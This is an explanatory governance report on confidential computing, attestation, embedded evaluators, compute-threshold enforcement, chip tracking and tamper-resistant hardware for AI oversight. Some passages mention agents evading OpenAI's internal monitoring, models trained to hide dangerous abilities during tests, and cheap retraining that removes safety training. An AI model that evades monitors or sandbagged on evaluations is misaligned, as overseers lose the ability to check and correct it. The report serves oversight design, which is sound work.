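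The claim still largely holds for training the most advanced models, which takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Each confidential server is still a separate protected area, and even Nvidia's newest racks, with 72 GPUs, would cover only a small part of a large training run. Ansari's rating is therefore fair for proofs about training but too pessimistic for audits of finished models.

Customers of the large AI companies can't yet use attestation directly. Ansari examined May 2026 documentation for Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's services. None let a customer check through its ordinary programming interface that a model was running in a TEE. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but did not offer this check for the models they host. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, not missing technology, and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator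 required the check.

The survey left out Microsoft's Azure. According to Bicakci, one service there runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine under a publicly verifiable attestation policy. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil also offer attestation. A hospital can therefore buy attestation now, though often not for the model it would prefer.

### Evaluators with access to the company

While TEE audits were still at the pilot stage, the two leading developers gave outside evaluators access under agreements. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access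 and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier project at OpenAI shows what people can find with such access. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. The researchers also learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. A TEE audit would have missed this unless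 someone had already thought to check for it and written code to do so.

| | Audit in a TEE | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | The score, and the evaluation code except for redacted parts | Much of what an employee sees at Anthropic; an agreed scope at OpenAI |
| What stays hidden from the evaluator | The weights, the data and everything outside the test | Whatever the agreement excludes |
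| What stays hidden from the developer | The test questions and the model's answers | Only what the evaluators can keep off the company's systems |
| How an outsider checks the result | Verifies the signature and compares the hashes | Relies on the evaluators' honesty and skill, and on what the company lets them publish |
| How the developer can limit the result | By choosing which model to submit and refusing to approve code | By setting the scope and requiring redactions; at OpenAI, also by asking for delays |

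A regulator that wants to compare several companies' models on the same secret test should use a TEE, because every company can then see that the others took the same test. But to find out whether a company's safety measures work in practice, the regulator needs people who can follow up on what they find.

Some tests require examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Trask and colleagues note that certain evaluators get direct access to weights for this purpose, usually because they already have close ties to the developer. Approved code could do some of this work in a TEE, but an evaluator exploring an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which code to write, and every change would need new approval.

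The two approaches can also support each other. A TEE audit gives the hash of the model that passed. If the public service offers no attestation, a customer can't tell whether it runs that model, but an evaluator inside the company could compare that hash with the hash of the weights on the production servers and publish the result.

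## Where it falls short as a governance control

The audit record for the discharge-letter model shows that model 7c1e scored 96.2 percent on test 40ab. Every entry can be correct even if the model is unsafe, its use is unlawful or its declared computing power is too low. A TEE cannot detect some of these problems. Others arise because the organisation under inspection owns the machine, or because the regulator distrusts the chip's maker.

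### A known model can still be unsafe

A hash identifies the weights, and the score is evidence only about the questions in the test. Model 7c1e did well on 2,000 dosage questions, but it may still leave allergies out of its letters. A broader test would help with that, but it would help less against a developer who trains a model to hide a dangerous ability during testing. A TEE would still sign the misleading score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls designing tests that withstand this kind of deception a very difficult open problem.

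A model can also become more capable after the audit. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three sources of ability beyond the base model:

- **More computing per answer.** DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- **Tools and surrounding software.** Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. The resulting system, Big Sleep, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.
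- **Restricted assets.** A government could combine a model with classified data or equipment that no outside tester has.

Most of these changes leave the weights alone, so the hash stays the same.

The best reply is to measure more than the weights. The auditor can test the whole service, including its instructions, tools and limit on tokens per request, and the attestation can then cover all of them. This works well for the hospital's service, which does one job, but less well for a model that anyone can call from their own software, because a customer can build an agent around it on a computer that provides no attestation.

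Attestation does catch retraining that undermines a model's safety training, because retraining changes the weights and an attested service running the altered model would fail the hash check. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which such retraining took ten examples and cost less than $0.20.

A hash cannot show how someone will use a model's answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

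### Permission to use the data

Suppose the hospital wants to train a model on its discharge letters to predict missed appointments. A TEE can prove which program ran on which data set, but it can't prove that the hospital meets the requirements of EU data protection law. The hospital needs a legal basis for the training and a purpose compatible with the reason it collected the records. If it relies on consent, the patients must have given it. If a clerk entered "yes" for a patient who refused, the TEE would process that patient's record without detecting the error.

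A TEE can still enforce a decision that people have made properly. The body responsible for the data could sign a permit that lists the data set's hash, the training program's measurement and an expiry date. The key management service would release the decryption key only if the hash and measurement matched and the permit had not expired, so the hospital could not use the letters in a different program without a new permit. If a patient withdrew, the body would issue a permit for a new data set without that patient's records, and the service would stop releasing the key to the old one.

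This arrangement proves that the hospital followed the permit, but not that the permit was lawful. To judge that, the regulator's lawyers need to read the permit and compare a sample of the consent records with what patients say they agreed to. The permit's expiry also has no effect on a model that has already left the environment.

### Machines that nobody declared

Suppose a regulator wants to enforce the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and that TEEs can count operations across a large training cluster. A developer trains a model partly on an attested cluster, where the TEEs count 8 × 10^24 operations, and partly on a second cluster unknown to the regulator, which adds 3 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the regulator sees only the attested count, which is below it.

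8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The model is over the threshold, but the regulator's records show it 20 percent below. The attested machines reported their own work correctly, but they cannot detect work done on the other machines. The records are therefore wrong even though nobody forged anything or broke into a TEE.

The hidden cluster does not need to be very large. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would finish the extra work in about 87 days.

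The regulator could make the simplest version of this trick harder by requiring an unbroken chain of hashes. The TEEs would sign a hash of the weights at the start and end of every training stage. If the developer trained the model on the hidden cluster between stages, the next stage would begin with weights that matched no earlier record. If the hidden training came last, the released model would not match the final hash.

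But the developer could use the hidden cluster without moving the model there. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a powerful "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller one. The attested cluster would receive that output as an ordinary text file. The regulator would have to ask where the text came from and how much computing it took to produce.

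Finding the hidden cluster therefore requires evidence from outside the TEE.

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identity and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Ansari considers this manageable because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced classes of chip. But a registry started now would have to trace millions of chips already sold, and sellers can falsify paperwork. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs in about seven months.

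A location check can test whether the paperwork is true. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows down the area. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away, but someone who had extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a computer in the approved location.

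*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same town.

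Nvidia plans to apply such checks more widely. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to run its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans on-site inspections (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. If a chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit its last known address, but the lost contact doesn't show where the chip went.

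**Power monitoring.** The 1,000 H100s in the example would draw about 1.25 megawatts, excluding cooling. This is about eight times the average draw Ansari cites for training BLOOM, an earlier language model, but it would hardly show in the electricity use of a 100-megawatt site. An observer also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use. Ansari found no published figures on how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

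A developer can also split training into separate jobs or across locations. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that BLOOM's training could, in theory, have been disguised as 58 separate jobs. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether the largest models can be trained this way.

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and look for unexplained cables. But visits are labour-intensive, as Ansari notes, and inspectors need to know which building to enter. Infrared satellite images may reveal the heat of a large undeclared data centre, but a small cluster inside an ordinary data centre is much harder to find.

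Together, these methods would make it risky to hide a very large cluster for long. They are less likely to catch a developer who is slightly over a threshold, as in this example. A regulator should therefore treat a total just below the limit as a reason to investigate.

The threshold also leaves out most of what happens after training. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by doing far more computing for each answer, which even a perfect count of training operations would not include.

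### When the owner is under inspection

The hospital can reduce the risk of physical attack by choosing a provider with guards and strict procedures. A regulator or treaty partner cannot choose the provider, because the firm or state being inspected owns the machine and the building and employs the guards.

Commercial TEEs were not designed to serve as a governance control, since their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for withstanding attacks by the most capable states, lists that exclusion as a gap in current AI chips. It also lists the Blackwell GPUs' dependence on a TEE in the main processor.

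The owner may not need to attack the TEE to get around it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a TEE makes it harder to falsify a record of a workload but does not stop the owner from running different software. A firm could run its approved training in the TEE on weekdays, then turn the protection off and run something else at the weekend. Enforcing limits on a machine's use therefore requires a mechanism the owner can't switch off, although a TEE can help prove what the machine did.

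Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would add two components to AI chips. A guarantee processor would monitor the chip's work, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering.

In the most robust design, the guarantee processor controls the only route for data and instructions into the chip. It can record which chips exchange data, count operations and combine its figures with those from other chips. It could then sign a statement that a model's training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip from running without a current licence.

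The enclosure could have a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Drilling or cutting through the mesh would change its electrical properties, which sensors would detect, and a battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off. If the device detected a breach, it would erase its keys so that it could no longer sign reports. A stricter version would also destroy the chip, perhaps by discharging capacitors through it. The enclosure must not trap the heat of a chip that uses up to 1,200 watts, and false alarms must be rare because each could ruin an expensive GPU.

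FlexHEG is not yet ready for use. The July 2024 *flex HEGs memo* predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is only a small part of the design. In April 2026, Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research and development.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced models. If chip makers began work now, older chips would reach that point in 3.7 to 7.9 years, between 2030 and 2034. Replacing a server's network card with a guarantee processor could be quicker, since it would not require a new GPU.

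Even a finished enclosure might not stop a state. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under the US standard for such devices, and they think states could probably break them, though nobody has publicly done so.

Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing. The hardware would not have to survive every attack, as long as an attack left traces that inspectors could find later. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in a similar way. Seals would also be quicker to introduce, because they can go on servers already in use.

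Inspecting a random sample of servers can reveal widespread tampering. Suppose a state opens 50 of its 1,000 sealed servers, and inspectors examine 60 chosen at random. If inspectors always recognise a broken seal, they have a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the state opens only one server, the chance falls to 6 percent.

The system therefore has to ensure that compromising a single server achieves almost nothing. If an inspector accepts any genuine signature, one stolen key could be used to sign false reports for a whole data centre. The inspector should instead require a separate report from every chip in the registry, so that a stolen key can hide only one chip's work.

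Ansari also argues that physical attacks do not scale, since even a state could not edit thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory. That is plausible for attacks on the inside of a chip but less convincing for current servers, because the parts for 1,000 memory devices like those in the DDRop attack would cost about $159,000. The difficulty would be installing and removing the devices without breaking seals, appearing on camera or prompting an employee to talk.

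Tamper evidence does not help against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. A state that has decided to leave a treaty can break every seal on the same day. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for checking past work but consider self-disabling hardware necessary for promises about future use. For the next several years, a treaty would have to rely on seals, inspections and the consequences of getting caught.

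### Misuse that the provider cannot see

A TEE that hides a patient's record from the provider also hides a request for help with a cyberattack. This weakens the oversight role that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes for cloud companies.

The provider can still play part of that role because it has its billing records. But it can no longer see the prompts, the replies, the code or the GPU's performance counters, which some proposals would use to measure computing power. A chip maker could make the counters usable again by letting approved software inside the TEE read them and report only a total.

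#### Monitoring inside the TEE

The provider could move its monitoring into the TEE along with the model. It would first publish a policy that lists what the monitor looks for, what it may report and who receives the reports. The monitor and the policy would be part of the measured software, so the hospital could check them before sending a record. The monitor would examine each prompt and reply, block those that break the rules, and report only what the policy allows.

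Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for powerful models. Users would get private access, and the hardware would guarantee that the model runs only with its safeguards in place. A separate monitor has an advantage over safety training because retraining the model doesn't remove the monitor.

The policy can allow reports with different amounts of detail:

| Report | Use | Risk to privacy |
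|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals for each type of misuse | Shows whether a problem is growing | Low, if the numbers are large |
| The account and the type of misuse | Lets the provider warn or suspend a customer | A false alarm may harm an innocent customer |
| The flagged passage | Lets a person judge the alarm | The reader may see a patient's details |
| An encrypted copy that only an independent panel can open | Allows an investigation later | The panel or its keys may be compromised |

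False alarms make the choice difficult. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people. An ordinary provider can ask staff to read the flagged conversations, but a provider that receives only totals can't tell which alarms are correct. A second, more careful model inside the TEE could remove many false alarms, but somebody would still have to read the flagged passage in the most serious cases.

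The monitor is hard to inspect. Its hash proves that it hasn't changed, but doesn't show what it flags. A developer could describe it as a detector of weapons requests but also train it to flag political views. Publishing the monitor would let outsiders test for this, but would also let attackers try requests against it until one passed. A confidential audit would avoid helping attackers, but users would have to trust the auditor.

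New kinds of misuse are even harder to detect. Monitors are designed to detect the misuse their developers anticipated, and providers often learn about new methods by reading old conversations, which they can't do if the service doesn't store them. Without stored conversations, the service also can't connect harmless-looking requests that an attacker has spread over many accounts or days.

#### Who can investigate

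If a discharge letter gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital has the prompt and the reply and can hand both to an investigator. A signed reply would also show which model produced it. But somebody who used the service to plan a crime has no reason to cooperate, so the investigator would have only the account details, the times and sizes of the requests, and whatever the monitor was allowed to keep.

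An encrypted copy can fill that gap if no single organisation can open it. The provider and an independent panel could each hold part of the key, with every opening recorded in a public log. This makes abuse harder, but the service could no longer promise that it keeps nothing.

Current services differ in how much evidence they keep. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it has little to investigate unless the user supplies the conversation. OpenAI's exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material preserves evidence of one type of crime. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule preserved far more before the company decided to soften it. According to Axios, OpenAI has previewed a safety system meant to work without retaining data.

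#### The case for each side

Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, support monitoring after release because developers can't foresee everything users will build. Heim and colleagues note that laws against child sexual abuse material already require providers to detect and report it, which is difficult for a provider that can't see any content.

Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Heavy monitoring may also drive people to other tools. Gomes argues this about access restrictions in general, and notes that people can now run capable models on their own computers, where no provider monitors their use. In a 2025 survey that Gomes cites, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using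 prohibited AI tools.

Monitoring inside the TEE is the best available compromise for types of misuse that a developer can define in advance. The hospital needs very little of it, because the provider knows who the customer is and the service only writes letters. A provider that offers a very capable model to anonymous users has a much stronger case for keeping encrypted copies of flagged requests. Before those users send anything, the provider should tell them that it keeps these copies.

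### Reliance on a few chip makers

A government that could force Intel, AMD or Nvidia to misuse its root key could make false reports pass attestation. A US hospital may find that risk acceptable, but China is unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof that the US is keeping to a treaty. The US would be equally wary of a Chinese company's signature.

Other countries have even less influence. Gomes cites estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. A 2024 study found public cloud sites with GPUs in only 30 countries.

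#### The sovereignty objection

Some proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely when their owner breaks a rule. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, because it would give the few countries that produce chips power over other countries' infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model for AI treaties, by contrast inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent and can't switch off a reactor.

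In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit such features.

Petrie and colleagues reply that hardware used only for verification gives states no new coercive power. This is true of the hardware alone, but law can change its effect. If a country allows medical AI to run only on attested chips, a chip maker can in practice disable a chip for that purpose by withdrawing its certificate. A country that writes attestation into its laws should therefore secure a right to appeal withdrawals and accept evidence from more than one maker.

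#### Cryptography that is hard to replace

An update can give software a new encryption method, but part of a chip's cryptography is fixed in its circuits. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium that if a built-in method becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware. A large quantum computer, for example, could break the signature methods that most chips use today. A treaty meant to last 20 years would outlast several generations of chips, so it should specify in advance how its members will retire an old method.

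#### Sharing the root of trust

An open design would let each side look for backdoors. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Each side could then open randomly chosen finished chips and compare the circuits with the published plans. The test destroys the chips, so it can cover only a sample, and a state might tamper with the remaining chips after the inspectors leave.

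Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers. All three would run the same check, and the device would accept the majority result. One dishonest processor could then neither approve a forbidden training run nor block a permitted one. But all three would see the data, so one dishonest processor might still leak a secret.

States could share control over the rules in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues describe updates that take effect only after a required number of governments sign them. No single government could then change what the chips allow, but one with its own chip factories could still make chips without the system.

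*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. Devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data, which would go to a separate facility for a confidential check. If the developer supplied altered data, the hashes would not match.

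The design also removes information that someone might hide in message timing or headers. When the two sides need random numbers, they generate them jointly so that neither can choose the result.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. That is far less than redesigning a GPU would cost, and the approach would work with chips that neither side trusts. But it covers only the cables with devices on them, so inspectors still have to search for hidden connections and undeclared clusters. Both sides also have to agree on a facility for the confidential checks.

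### Matching the aim to the evidence

| Governance aim | What a TEE contributes | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a model passed a safety test | A signed score tied to the exact weights and questions | A test that predicts real harm, and an audit of the tools around the model |
| Show that an organisation used personal data lawfully | Proof of which program ran on which data | A lawful permit, accurate consent records and legal review |
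| Keep training below a computing limit | In future, a count from the declared machines | A chip registry, location checks, power data, inspections and questions about imported training data |
| Check a firm or state that owns its machines | Evidence that is hard to fake through software alone | Seals, cameras, inspections and a separate report from every registered chip |
| Prevent a forbidden use of chips | Little, since the owner can run other software | Legal penalties now; guarantee processors and self-disabling enclosures if they become available |
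| Detect misuse of a private AI service | Proof of which monitor is running and what it may report | An audit of the monitor, and independent investigators with access to some evidence |
| Verify a treaty between rivals | A report signed by a chip maker that one side may distrust | Open designs, several chip makers, or checks on network traffic that need no shared processor |
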